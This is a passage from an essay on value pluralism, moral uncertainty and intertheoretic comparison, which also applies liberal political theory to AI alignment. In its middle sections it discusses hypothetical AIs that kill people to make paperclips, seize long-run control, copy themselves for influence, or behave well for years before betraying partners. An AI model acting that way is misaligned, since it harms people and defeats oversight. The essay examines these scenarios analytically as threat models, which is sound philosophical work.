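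Broome's newer argument uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student in occupied France who had to choose between looking after his mother and escaping to join the Free French forces in Britain. If the escape gradually became safer, the case for leaving would seem to grow steadily stronger. Vagueness explains this, because leaving would be better under an increasing number of precise definitions of "better". But if there were a range in which each option was definitely not better than the other, as Raz's view implies, the case for leaving would seem not to get stronger within that range. Broome calls this evidence inconclusive.

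Chang replies in the next chapter that we can settle a vague question by decision. If a man is borderline bald, we can agree to call him bald, and no question remains. But someone who decides to call the law career "better" hasn't answered her question about the two careers. Defenders of vagueness suggest that the question only feels open because so much depends on it. Chang answers with the example of a teacher who must judge which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful. Little depends on the answer, yet declaring one more beautiful wouldn't settle the question.

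Chang's objection counts against the idea that the problem is merely about words. It less clearly supports parity, because a person who learns that her two careers are on a par may also feel that she hasn't got the answer she wanted. The dispute has some practical importance, because the student's position depends on whether Raz or Broome is right about the options. Raz thinks reason allows the student to choose either, whereas Broome thinks that neither choice is definitely permissible, though one may be closer to being so. Philosophers also disagree about whether someone who keeps switching between such options makes a mistake.

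### How a pluralist chooses

Many pluralists, including Thomas Nagel, appeal to *practical wisdom*, Aristotle's name for the good judgement people show in particular decisions but can't reduce to rules. An experienced nurse may see that a patient needs the truth today and comfort tomorrow without being able to state a principle that covers both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that this makes judgement a kind of magical vision. Pluralists can't explain such judgement as an ability to see which option contains more goodness, since that would bring back the single value they reject.

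Stocker tries to make the process less mysterious by suggesting that a person choosing between lying on a beach and discussing philosophy can ask which would make for a better day. Chang similarly thinks that we always compare things in some particular respect, such as how good they are as careers. But if "a better day" is a single value and the beach and the philosophy both contribute to it, Stocker's view looks like monism again. Stocker denies that it is a single value and thinks we can make such judgements without measuring anything.

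Pluralists could also give some values priority. One value *trumps* another if any amount of it outranks any amount of the other. This gives definite answers, but often implausible ones. Chang describes an emergency doctor who could save lives for 20 hours a day but works 16 and spends some of the remaining time on good meals. If life trumped the pleasure of food, those meals would all be wrong. A more moderate rule gives a value priority only above some threshold. According to Tucker, William Galston wouldn't count a theory with a complete hierarchy of values as pluralist.

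Raz thinks reasons often only make options *eligible*. If no reason decides between a career in music and one in law, a person may simply pick one without acting against reason, because neither option is worse. Chang thinks she can also commit herself to music and so create a new reason to pursue it, which can guide her when someone later offers her a job in law. Chang accepts that people may also drift into an option without such a commitment.

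Both suggestions work better for careers than for moral decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that someone may choose a pear over a banana just because she feels like it, but doubts that we can defend a moral choice this way. If the villagers asked why the trustees hadn't rebuilt their homes, "we felt like funding clinics" would be a poor answer. "We committed ourselves to clinics" might not satisfy them either, since they would want to know what justified the commitment.

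Pluralism gives some guidance, although critics conclude that it gives none. A pluralist can reject any option that is worse than another in every respect. For example, the trustees could turn down a programme that scored 6 for welfare, 6 for priority to the worst off and 6 for justice, because programme B scores 8, 7 and 7.

A trustee can often narrow her options further without a precise formula. Suppose she thinks welfare, priority and justice all matter, and can compare them at least roughly on one scale. She doesn't give welfare an exact weight, but she thinks anything below 20 per cent or above 60 per cent would be unreasonable. If she divides the remaining weight between priority and justice in the ratio 7 to 5, programme C comes first when welfare's weight is below about 27 per cent, B comes first when it is higher, and A never comes first within her range. So she can rule out A but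 may have to choose between B and C without a further reason. If she could narrow the range to 30 to 60 per cent, B would always come first.

The objection is therefore right that pluralism sometimes leaves a choice open where monism would not. Monists have ties too, but a small improvement to one option breaks a tie, whereas it doesn't break the deadlock between the two careers. How serious this is depends on how often such deadlocks occur. Berlin and Williams thought that some conflicts between values have no rational solution and that it is a mistake to demand one.

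### How pluralism differs from doubt

A pluralist and a morally uncertain person may make the same choices. Suppose one trustee, Maria, thinks welfare, priority to the worst off and justice all matter, with weights of about 40, 35 and 25 per cent. Another, Daniel, thinks only one of the three corresponding theories is true and gives them credences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. If Daniel maximises expected choiceworthiness, his calculation is the same as Maria's, and they both vote for B.

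Daniel has reason to hope that further argument will settle the matter. If a new defence of theory 1 raised his credence in it to 0.80, he would switch to programme A, and if he became certain of it, he would stop giving the other theories any weight. Maria might also change her mind, since she could be wrong about the facts, the weights or pluralism itself. But while she remains a pluralist, she doesn't expect to discover that only one of her three values was real.

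They would also look back on their vote differently. If Daniel came to believe theory 1, he would conclude that the foundation had never had a special duty to the villagers, and that he had been mistaken to give such a duty any weight. Maria believes that voting for B leaves a real duty to the villagers partly unfulfilled, so she has a reason to tell them so and to propose rebuilding their homes when the foundation next has money to spend.

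## Shared rules among agents with different values

Maria and Daniel can work together easily because their views favour the same programme. Suppose instead that three trustees are each certain of a different theory: Ann of theory 1, Ben of theory 2 and Clara of theory 3. Since Ann is certain of her theory, neither doubt nor pluralism gives her a reason to give up programme A. The three could still agree on a rule, such as taking turns to decide where each year's money goes. Ann would then accept programme C in Clara's year while still thinking it a poor use of the money.

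Liberal political philosophers propose something similar for whole societies. They leave open what is good and look for rules under which people with different aims can live together. "Liberal" here means the tradition of individual rights and toleration, which people on both the left and the right can support.

### A consensus and a truce

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls asked how a free society could stay stable when its citizens hold religious and moral doctrines that contradict each other. He thought such disagreement was the normal result of free thought, because the evidence on moral questions is complicated and people with very different experiences interpret it differently. He argued that only oppression could keep everyone loyal to one doctrine, so citizens should seek agreement on narrower questions, such as which basic liberties everyone has and how a government may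 use its power.

In sixteenth-century Europe, Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. If they tolerated each other only because neither side could win, either would stop as soon as it was strong enough. Rawls called this kind of truce a *modus vivendi*. In an *overlapping consensus*, people accept the same rules for moral reasons from their own doctrines, so they would keep the rules even if their own side became stronger. A Christian may believe that forced faith is worthless, a Kantian that people are entitled to direct their own lives, and a utilitarian that basic liberties make people happier.

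The trustees' rota could be either a truce or a consensus. Suppose they adopted it because the foundation's statutes require all three signatures on every grant. Ben and Clara both rank programme C first, so if the statutes changed to let any two trustees decide, they could fund C every year. Ben and Clara would then end the rota if it was only a truce, but keep it if they thought it wrong to shut Ann out. Until the statutes change, an outsider would find it hard to tell which it was. Rawls thought a truce could gradually become a consensus, as people who lived under the rules came to value them.

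In "Two Concepts of Liberty", Isaiah Berlin argued that if basic values conflict and no formula ranks them, people can't avoid choosing between them, so the freedom to choose is very important. George Crowder and John Gray objected in the 1990s that this doesn't follow, because pluralists count liberty as only one value among several. If no formula ranks these values, none ranks liberty above piety or social order, and a ruler who restricts freedom to preserve a traditional way of life may be making a choice that pluralism allows. Berlin told an interviewer that he believed in both pluralism and liberalism but saw no logical connection between them.

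I think the objection is correct, but a weaker argument still holds. A ruler who closes the monasteries may believe that the monks lose nothing of value. If pluralism is true, she is probably mistaken and has at least some reason to hesitate, though other reasons can outweigh it. Rawls's consensus has the advantage that monists can join it too.

### Paperclips and pleasure

Writers on AI risk often imagine a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Given enough power, it would kill everyone to turn the atoms in their bodies into paperclips. In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), Carlsmith points out that total utilitarianism has the same implication in theory. Human bodies are an inefficient way of producing pleasure, so an all-powerful utilitarian could increase the total by replacing them with whatever produces the most pleasure from the same matter and energy. The same argument applies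 to anyone who wants as much as possible of some ideal pattern, because existing people don't fit it.

One reader replied that a sensible utilitarian counts people's enjoyment of their own lives and freedoms, so toleration already counts toward total welfare. That is true as long as those people exist, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with replacing them with others who would enjoy themselves more.

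Carlsmith thinks the machine and the utilitarian both lack what he calls niceness, which involves giving other agents' preferences some intrinsic weight. If a human woke up in an alien civilisation and was strong enough to destroy it, the aliens' desire not to die would be a reason not to kill them. He doesn't go as far as preference utilitarianism, which holds that only satisfying preferences matters, because that view would have to give weight to the wishes of sadists.

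He then separates two worries about an AI whose values differ from ours. The first is that it might kill people, steal from them and overthrow their governments. The second is that its values, instead of ours, might determine what happens to civilisation in the long run, so that the future contains almost nothing we care about. People often conflate the two by saying that the AI has "the wrong values". The first worry concerns aggression, which almost every society forbids and which people may resist by force. If five attackers break into your house to kill you, you may kill all five if you have no other way to survive, although you may not run over five bystanders because they are blocking your way to hospital. It is much less clear what you may do to someone who merely wants the future to go differently.

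### The people who like paperclips

Carlsmith isolates the second worry by imagining humans who love paperclips. They are kind and law-abiding, and they spend most of their own money on paperclips, which they stack in their garages and gardens. A liberal would leave them alone, just as she would a neighbour who collects stamps or watches bad television.

Someone who objects to the paperclips has what Carlsmith calls a *meddling preference*, a preference about what other people do with things that are properly theirs. Most theories of the good generate such preferences because they rank whole worlds, including what people do in their own garages. Ann's theory 1 ranks a world in which the neighbour enjoys Mozart above one in which he half enjoys the television. If she is also a consequentialist, her only reasons not to interfere are the practical drawbacks of doing so.

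Now suppose the people who like paperclips are also cleverer and better organised than everyone else. They become more powerful than all other groups combined through honest trade, which benefits the rest of us too. They never break a law or harm anyone. Everyone else keeps a share of resources that would seem enormous today, but nearly all the rest of the reachable universe becomes paperclips.

Carlsmith considers turning distant galaxies into paperclips a "catastrophic waste of potential", even if basic liberal rules are secure. He much prefers joy, understanding, beauty and love to paperclips. But nobody would be robbed, because the galaxies never belonged to us. Trying to prevent this outcome is therefore more like racing another country to settle an empty territory than like repelling an invasion. He thinks people may compete for those resources, but stealing or killing to win would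 make them the aggressors.

A society could follow shared rules perfectly and still lose love, beauty and even consciousness, for example if everyone who cared about these goods was gradually outcompeted. Carlsmith concludes that some people must also promote these goods and have enough power to preserve them.

### Whose wishes should guide a powerful AI

People could also leave the question of what is good to a procedure. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed one for a future AI far more capable than any human. The AI would work out what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they would like to be. It would act on these "extrapolated" wishes only where they agree, which is what "coherent" means here. In the later version described in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI considers what most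 existing humans would want if they knew everything it knew, had thought through all the arguments and understood themselves perfectly. Nearly all of them might want not to be turned into paperclips, for example, and still disagree about much else.

According to LessWrong's *coherent extrapolated volition*, Yudkowsky thought that where people's wishes diverge, the AI should keep acceptable possibilities open rather than decide for them. He soon considered his 2004 text obsolete. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* explains that the text confused a procedure for getting started with a description of a nice place to live. The same entry lists as a main problem that human values may not converge. If they don't, the AI would have little to act on.

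The designers must also decide whose wishes to extrapolate before the procedure can begin. Yudkowsky imagined programmers who could have the AI extrapolate only their own wishes, and advised them to include all of humanity. His reasons included fairness and acting as they would want other programmers to act in their place. Carlsmith thinks that, for the same reasons, the programmers should plausibly also include AIs that matter morally, if such AIs already share the world with us. If the programmers could exclude AIs because their different values would make the future worse by human standards, they could also exclude every other human, since other humans have different values too.

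Wei Dai, in a comment on Carlsmith's essay, objected that humanity should keep its options open, since it could always share power with AIs later. If it shared power now, our descendants might discover after long reflection that some moral theory is definitely right, but by then control only a small part of the universe. Carlsmith answered that the programmers could make the same argument against sharing power with the rest of humanity. Dai replied that the cases differ because a small group that keeps all the power invites conflict with everyone who distrusts it. Dai added that small groups easily become overconfident in moral philosophy and have a poor record in it, so the programmers have reason to distrust themselves.

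These differences explain why the programmers should include other humans, but I don't think they justify leaving AIs out. Powerful AIs might also fight if humans excluded them, and humanity might be overconfident about ethics too. Dai's better point is that extrapolating everyone's wishes avoids taking power from people who already have it, whereas including AIs might give them power they never had.

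Including AIs creates another difficulty because they are easy to copy. If every AI counts equally, someone could gain influence by making a million copies of one that shares her tastes. My Favourite Theory has a similar problem, since its verdict can change when someone divides a theory into versions. Tamsin Leake suggested in the same discussion that everyone should get the influence they would have had if nobody had seized power unfairly. To apply this rule, the designers would first have to agree on what is fair.

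### Many sources of authority

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption behind such procedures that rational agents with enough time, information and reasoning ability would come to agree on a single ethics. They call this assumption the Axiom of Rational Convergence and compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which geometers can replace with a different axiom to get an equally consistent geometry. They also doubt it on empirical grounds, because some disagreements persist when people have more education and more time to think.

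That evidence is relevant but not decisive. It comes from ordinary people with somewhat more education, whereas Yudkowsky's proposal concerns people who know everything a superhuman AI knows. His AI also doesn't need complete agreement, since it acts only where their wishes coincide. But nobody can observe these idealised people to find out how much they would agree on, so it seems unwise to rely on their agreeing about very much.

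Leibo and colleagues would replace the question of what humanity really values with the question of how people can live together. Part of their answer is *appropriateness*, a community's sense of what to do or avoid in a given setting (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*). For example, swearing may be appropriate for an AI that helps write comedy but not for one that teaches kindergarten. They see no reason to look for a single standard that covers both, and they expect that a system designed to please every audience would not please any of them.

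They argue that courts, legislatures and habits of compromise hold a society together, even if its members never come to share basic values. Every decision about a shared AI system disappoints somebody, so it matters that the losers still accept the process. In their 2025 paper, they add that people may also obey a rule out of habit, for profit or because the state enforces it. Of these reasons, only acceptance of the process resembles Rawls's consensus. Fear and profit can sustain a truce only until the balance of power changes.

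The practical proposal is *polycentric*, or many-centred, governance, an idea that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom did much to develop. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) recounts that she studied how communities manage water and fisheries, and found governments, private companies and civic groups sharing the work without a central authority. Applied to AI, this would mean having many systems that are under different authorities and that communities could adapt to their own norms, rather than training a single system to represent many views.

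Polycentric governance still requires some rules that apply to everyone. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which draws on American federalism, recommends coordinating to prevent catastrophic concentrations of power while letting societies experiment with different ways of balancing the state, companies and other groups. *Positive Alignment* (2026) contrasts oversight by many legitimate authorities with Chinese law, which requires generative AI to conform to the Communist Party's "core socialist values". Authority outside China is also less dispersed than these proposals recommend. *Lost in Translation* (2026) found that particular institutions, regions and industries still decide what ethical values mean for AI and how to enforce them.

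### Alignment as a problem of governance

To "align" an AI is usually to make it act on human intentions or values. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that this leaves out whose values they are. He borrows a model from economics in which a *principal* delegates a task to an *agent*, as shareholders do to a manager. When the agent is an AI, things can go wrong in three ways:

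- *Objectives*: the goal in the program is a poor substitute for the real goal.
- *Information*: the people in charge can't tell what the system is doing or why.
- *Principals*: the system serves some people's aims at the expense of others'.

The stated goal of predictive policing is to reduce crime, but designers can't observe future crime, so they train the system on past arrests. Arrest records partly reflect where police have patrolled. The system sends more officers to heavily policed districts, where they make more arrests, and those arrests make the districts look even more dangerous. Residents can't inspect the system or change its goal. Even with perfect data, it might serve the police department well and the residents badly.

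LaCroix thinks that anyone asking whether an AI is aligned should also ask whether it is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to align it. The answers depend on institutions, such as regulators who limit what companies may optimise, independent auditors, and procedures through which affected people can contest a decision. He also predicts that alignment becomes harder as systems become more general and affect more people. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has a precise task and few people with competing interests in it, while a general-purpose chatbot has no single precise task and affects many people whose interests compete. His claim is about the structure of the problem, and he doesn't test it statistically.

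Some philosophers hope that people who disagree about values can at least agree on a fair procedure for setting an AI's goals. LaCroix accepts that this would reduce conflict between principals, but a perfectly fair committee could still choose a bad measure of crime or fail to understand the system it approved. He also doubts the procedure would be completely fair, because people with more expertise and better access to information would have more influence.

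### Whether the rules are neutral

Communities can also have terrible rules. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that many societies once considered slavery appropriate. If slaveholders may adapt an AI to their norms, the people they enslave need protection from those norms. Whoever protects them has to reject the community's standard.

Critics object that toleration is itself a substantive value. Carlsmith concedes this, saying that liberalism isn't a fully "neutral arbiter" and that people probably need specifically human values to decide where its limits are. For example, parents may run their own households but may not torture their children there. If people become able to create suffering minds on a home computer, he thinks privacy shouldn't protect that either. He is less sure about property, for instance whether a government may tax rich people who like paperclips to help poor people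 who like staples.

The idea of a boundary doesn't settle such cases. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay pointed out that adults override a child's wishes both when they abuse her and when they have her vaccinated. We distinguish the two by the harm they do, and people disagree about harm. Sometimes each side can claim that the other has crossed a boundary. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. The baker appeals to his freedom of conscience, and the couple appeal to their right to equal treatment.

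Rawls gave a partial answer by distinguishing neutrality of aim from neutrality of effect. A government can avoid trying to promote any particular doctrine, even though its laws will inevitably make some ways of life harder to maintain. This won't satisfy someone who believes that heresy sends people to hell, since she thinks a government that permits it is failing in its most important duty.

The critics are right that the rules aren't neutral, but a rule can express a value and still require much less agreement than a theory of the good does. Ann, Ben and Clara need to agree only on their rota, not on how to weigh welfare against justice. I think disputes about who counts morally are a more serious problem. People who disagree about the moral status of embryos, animals or AIs can't settle the dispute by agreeing to respect each other's boundaries, because they disagree about who has boundaries.

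### What happens when power shifts

The other main objection is that people respect each other's boundaries only while they have similar amounts of power. Suppose two groups each hold half of a territory worth 100. If one attacks, it loses 20 in the fighting, win or lose, and the winner takes the whole territory. An attacker whose chance of winning is p can expect 100p − 20, which is more than the 50 it already has when p is above 0.7. A truce is therefore stable while the groups are evenly matched, but it fails if one becomes much stronger.

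Suppose the stronger group also thinks breaking the agreement is wrong and counts it as a loss of 40. Even with certain victory, attacking is then worth only 100 − 20 − 40 = 40, less than the 50 it gets from peace, so it doesn't attack. This is roughly the stability Rawls hoped for. But if the whole territory is worth 1,000, certain victory is worth 940 and peace only 500, so the group attacks. Carlsmith notes a similar problem for moral views on which a constraint can be overridden when the stakes are high enough, since the amount of pleasure or paperclips that a powerful agent could produce would soon exceed any fixed limit. A commitment to the rules will therefore hold at very high stakes only if it isn't treated as a finite quantity to weigh against everything else.

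Advanced AI could make power very unequal. Steven Byrnes gave several reasons for pessimism in the discussion of Carlsmith's essay, though he took no firm position. Attack might become much easier than defence. Humans who want allies have to win them over, but an AI could copy itself. Most people cooperate sincerely because of innate social drives, and those who don't are usually impulsive. An AI without such drives could behave well for years and betray its partners as soon as that became profitable. Byrnes thinks designers could build capable AIs that really care about following norms, but he sees a risk that more ruthless ones would outcompete them.

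Carlsmith replies that humans and AIs may have comparable power during important stages of the transition, even if they don't afterwards. Fair terms could then give AIs with different values a reason to cooperate, and would reduce the need to trust any single all-powerful agent. This is a good reason to agree on rules early, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will follow them later.

Carl Shulman suggested in the same discussion that two AIs might make such an agreement last by openly building a third AI to carry it out, then taking turns handing over their resources to it in small amounts. Neither would have to trust the other with much at any one step, and by the end neither would have the means to break the agreement. They would have to do this while both still had resources to hand over, and both would need to understand the third AI well enough to know what it would do.

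## Can the stakes of different moral theories be compared?

Ann, Ben and Clara can agree on a rota without measuring how much each of them has at stake. But a trustee who is unsure which of their moral theories is true, and who wants to maximise expected choiceworthiness (MEC), has to compare how much is at stake on each theory. This is called an *intertheoretic comparison*.

So far the trustees have assumed that a point on theory 1 is worth the same as a point on theory 2 or 3. Suppose they multiply all of theory 1's scores by a factor k. Their sums become:

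- Programme A: 4k + 0.5
- Programme B: 3.2k + 4.2
- Programme C: 6

B wins with 7.4 when k is 1. A wins if k is above 4.625, and C wins if k is below about 0.56. The trustees could therefore justify any of the three programmes by choosing a suitable value of k.

### The sceptics' case

Theory 1 doesn't determine which factor to choose. The usual way to assign scores to a theory's options, which comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work on games, uses the theory's ranking of lotteries. Programme B scores 8 on theory 1 because theory 1 ranks it equal to an 80 per cent chance of A (worth 10) and a 20 per cent chance of C (worth 0). Multiplying every score by ten doesn't change how theory 1 ranks any option or lottery. If a moral theory is only a ranking, it makes no sense to ask whether a point on theory 1 is worth more than a point on theory 3.

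This difficulty led Edward Gracely to endorse My Favourite Theory and Brian Hedden to reject moral hedging altogether. It is also puzzling what could make such a comparison true, since at least one of the two theories must be false.

Hedden adds that even natural comparisons lead to absurd results. Total utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while average utilitarians want the highest average. In one example, a policy would raise the world's population from 6 to 24 billion and halve average happiness from 10 to 5, so total happiness would rise from 60 billion to 120 billion. If a unit of total happiness is worth the same as a unit of average happiness, the policy gains 60 billion under total utilitarianism and loses 5 under average utilitarianism. Under MEC, a person should therefore support it unless her credence in total utilitarianism is below about one in 12 billion. Changing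 the exchange rate does not remove the problem, because for any given fall in average happiness, average utilitarianism dominates when the population increase is small and total utilitarianism dominates when it is large.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that nobody would accept this argument about a factual question. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Until physicists did the calculations, that possibility would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected value. This was no reason to think that the end of the world would matter less if Teller was right. If Hedden's result is absurd, the problem may be how MEC treats small probabilities.

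MacAskill and colleagues also point out that people compare moral views all the time. Someone might say that Laura used to think stealing from big corporations was mildly wrong and now thinks it outrageous. The sceptic can answer that this only means stealing has moved down Laura's ranking of acts. They object that rank can't explain why it seems sensible to avoid meat because of a modest credence that animals have rights. That won't persuade a sceptic who already rejects such reasoning, but it shows how much she has to give up.

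### Common ground

The easiest comparisons are between theories that share a value. Suppose a person is unsure whether only welfare matters or whether beauty matters too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral decisions describes her as certain that welfare has value and uncertain only about beauty. It is then natural for her to treat a unit of welfare as worth the same on both theories and compare everything else to it. Andrew Sepielli and Christian Tarsney have proposed methods of this kind. The two versions of theory 1 that differ only over insects are easy to compare this way because they agree about people.

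Defining agreement is harder. Sepielli first proposed, roughly, that if two theories agree about the relative sizes of two gaps between options, each gap is the same size on both theories. MacAskill and colleagues test this on utilitarianism and a theory that gives priority to the worse off (the trustees' theories 1 and 2). Annie and Betty are both 16, and a drug would give each nine more years. On both theories, saving both girls is twice as good as saving one. One girl's extra years are worth 25 − 16 = 9 on the utilitarian theory. If the other theory measures a life by the square root of its length, they are worth √25 − √16 = 1. So one point on the priority theory should equal 9 utilitarian points.

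But if Annie and Betty are at 64, the utilitarian value is still 9, while the priority theory's value is √73 − √64, or about 0.54. One point on the priority theory should now equal about 17 utilitarian points. The two theories agree in both cases, yet the cases give different exchange rates, and Sepielli abandoned the proposal.

In his dissertation, Tarsney looks instead for a shared category of reasons, such as reasons to promote beauty. This can also lead to contradiction. For example, three theories might each recognise two values. On the first, a unit of pleasure is worth a unit of knowledge. On the second, a unit of knowledge is worth a unit of beauty. On the third, a unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure. If each value is worth the same on every theory that includes it, the first two theories imply that beauty and pleasure are worth the same, which contradicts the third. Tarsney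 answers that anyone who takes all three theories seriously needs a belief that explains why some value is worth more on one theory than on another. MacAskill and colleagues think this begs the question, because sceptics deny that such a person needs any such belief.

Tarsney also suggests that a pluralist theory can be used to compare two monist ones. Suppose Abel doesn't know whether pleasure matters, or achievement, or both, but is sure how they would weigh against each other if both did. He can use that exchange rate to compare the theory on which only pleasure matters with the theory on which only achievement does. The trustees could do the same with Maria's pluralism, provided they have a view about how welfare, priority and justice would trade off if all three mattered. This method doesn't work for someone who thinks the values would be incomparable.

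Utilitarianism and Kantian ethics are much further apart. A utilitarian may regard a broken promise as bad only because of its effects, while a Kantian may condemn it regardless of them. W. D. Ross's theory gives weight both to promises and to doing good, so it might offer a way to compare the two theories' stakes, but a Kantian who refuses to trade promises against welfare would reject its exchange rate.

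### A universal scale

MacAskill and colleagues, and separately Jennifer Carr, have suggested that all moral theories use one scale of choiceworthiness. Two moral theories could then assign different amounts of the same quantity to one act, just as two physicists can disagree about the mass of a star without first agreeing on an exchange rate between their theories.

On this view, a moral theory contains more than a ranking of options. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Sophie, who values her family's welfare above that of strangers and then decides that everyone's welfare matters equally. She could decide that her relationships add no value, so her family matters less than she had thought, or that she is related to everyone in the way that counts, so strangers matter more. Either way, she would rank every option the same. But the first change might reasonably disappoint her, while the second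 might give her a new sense of connection with strangers. MacAskill and colleagues call the second view an *amplified* version of the first because all the stakes are higher.

Theory 1 and its tenfold version are then two rival theories, and the trustees must decide how likely each is. A wins if they give the tenfold version more than about 40 per cent of their credence in theory 1, and otherwise B wins.

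The Stanford entry raises the objection that there may be no such quantity. The numbers may be only a convenient way to represent how a theory ranks risky options, in which case Sophie's two views are one theory that she might reach by two routes. It is also unclear what could be evidence for one amplification over another, since they all rank options the same way. MacAskill and colleagues recommend the ordinary methods of ethics, such as intuitions about cases. They think it clearly implausible, for example, that an extra year of healthy life for a typical person in a rich country is worth a million times as much on a priority view as on utilitarianism. And if Sophie changed her mind because she wanted a simpler theory, the version without special relationships fits her reasons better.

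That intuition rules out extreme exchange rates, but even a small credence in one could change the decision. If the trustees gave 0.4 per cent of their credence in theory 1 to a version with stakes a thousand times higher, A would win. They would have to defend very small differences in credence between theories that rank everything identically.

### Equal ranges and equal variances

A third approach is to adopt a fair exchange rate between theories rather than look for the true one. *Normalisation* rescales each theory's scores so that the theory's influence on a decision depends only on the person's credence in it. In 2000, Ted Lockhart proposed treating the gap between the best and worst options in every choice as equal on all theories. If the trustees give the worst programme on each theory a score of 0 and the best a score of 1, B gets 0.72 overall, C gets 0.60 and A gets 0.40. These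 results would stay the same if theory 1's original scores were all multiplied by ten.

The trouble is that the exchange rate between two theories varies from one choice to the next. Suppose a person has equal credence in theories P, Q and R and considers three proposals, one at a time. Rejecting a proposal is worth 0 on every theory, and accepting it is worth:

| | Theory P | Theory Q | Theory R |
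|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal | 1 | 1 | −10 |
| Second proposal | 1 | −10 | 1 |
| Third proposal | −10 | 1 | 1 |
| All three together | −8 | −8 | −8 |

Lockhart's rule treats the gap of 1 and the gap of 10 as equal, so each proposal passes by two theories to one. But if she accepts all three proposals, the result is worse according to every theory than if she had rejected them all. Sepielli objected to the rule because it can lead to sequences like this.

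Equalising the ranges over all possible choices would fix the exchange rate, but some theories place no limit on how good an outcome can be, so they have no range to equalise. Even when the theories do have limits, the result can be unfair. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, a woman could lie to a murderer at her door to save her family. She has 1 per cent credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99 per cent in a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is 10 billion people living in agony. Equalising the ranges makes the lie as bad under absolutism as that outcome is under utilitarianism. On this method she ought not to lie, even if her credence in absolutism falls to a millionth of 1 per cent.

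Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord proposed in 2020 to equalise the *variance* instead. Variance measures how widely a theory's scores are spread around their average, so it reflects all the options and not just the two extremes. An absolutist theory puts nearly every option at the top or the bottom of its scale, which gives it a large variance for its range, so equalising the variances shrinks its scale.

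On theory 1 the three programmes score 10, 8 and 0, with an average of 6. The differences from the average are 4, 2 and −6. Their squares average 18.67, which is the variance, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 4.32. Dividing each difference by 4.32 gives the normalised scores. The trustees do the same for the other theories and weight the results by credence:

| | Theory 1 (0.40) | Theory 2 (0.35) | Theory 3 (0.25) | Weighted total |
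|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 0.93 | −1.35 | −1.31 | −0.43 |
| Programme B | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Programme C | −1.39 | 1.03 | 1.11 | 0.08 |

B wins. If the trustees multiply theory 1's scores by ten, the differences and the standard deviation also grow tenfold, so the normalised scores stay the same.

MacAskill and colleagues give two arguments for equalising the variance of theories' scores rather than some other measure of spread. The first is that a theory that scores all options equally never affects a decision, so a theory's influence plausibly depends on how far its scores are from uniform. If we treat the scores as coordinates, equalising this distance is the same as equalising variance. The second argument draws on the idea of voting power. Suppose a person slightly raises her credence in one theory before knowing how the rest of her credence is divided. Theories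 have equal influence if her choices then improve by the same expected amount, judged by that theory, whichever theory it is. Equalising variance is again the only method that achieves this.

But the method's result depends on how the trustees count their options. Suppose the clinics in B and the homes in C could each follow any of ten morally equivalent designs. The trustees now have 21 options, and C beats B by 0.09 to 0.05. To prevent this, MacAskill and colleagues add a *measure*, which gives each option a size, with the sizes adding up to 1. If each programme has a size of one third, the ten clinic designs share that third and B wins again. But if the health campaign had a size of 1/21, C would win even without the extra designs. The Stanford entry doubts that there is any principled way to choose the measure.

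The trustees must also decide which options to include. If they include every possible option, nobody can do the calculation. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to include only the available options, but then the result can depend on an option that nobody chooses. If A is withdrawn, the gap between B and C becomes equally large on every theory, and C wins by 0.60 to 0.40. In any choice between two options of equal size, the method gives the same result as My Favourite Option, so it ignores stakes and approves all three proposals in the earlier example.

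They defend variance normalisation only as a fallback for theories with no true exchange rate, so they deny that its shifting rates contradict each other. But accepting the three proposals scores −8 on each theory separately, which is bad whether or not the theories are comparable. Gustafsson also counts variance normalisation among the methods that fail his test with sequences of choices.

Normalisation has strange implications if normalised scores are taken to measure what is really at stake. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Meursault, who gradually stops believing in value. He first decides that art has no value, then other people's welfare, and finally his own happiness. He would naturally say that less and less is at stake. But under normalisation, each loss would make his remaining values more important, until the last one suddenly vanished.

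### Theories without numbers

All three approaches assume that each theory assigns numbers to acts. The Stanford entry reports Tarsney's objection that moral theories differ too much in structure for this. A Kantian may sort acts into those that violate the Categorical Imperative, Kant's supreme moral principle, and those that don't, without holding that murder is ten times as wrong as lying. Common-sense morality treats some wrongs as worse than others but rarely specifies by how much. A theory with incomparable values may not even rank all the options.

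Voting methods such as the Borda count can handle theories that only rank options, but it is not obvious how to combine them with theories that supply numbers. MacAskill and colleagues first consider working in stages. Suppose a person has these credences:

- 4/9 in a theory that only ranks the options, with X above Y above Z
- 2/9 in a theory that scores them 20, 10 and 0
- 3/9 in a comparable theory that scores them 0, 10 and 20

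She first combines the two theories that assign numbers to the options. Together they favour Z and have a credence of 5/9, so they outvote the other theory and Z wins. Now suppose she rejects the second theory and divides its credence proportionally between the other two. The first theory then has a credence of 4/7 and the third 3/7, so X wins, even though the theory she rejected ranks X first.

They therefore "very tentatively" propose that she use a single step, turning each bare ranking into Borda scores and giving those scores the same variance as the other theories. X then wins both before and after she changes her mind. If theory 3 only ranked the foundation's programmes, this method would still select B, which would score 0.30 against 0.11 for C and −0.41 for A.

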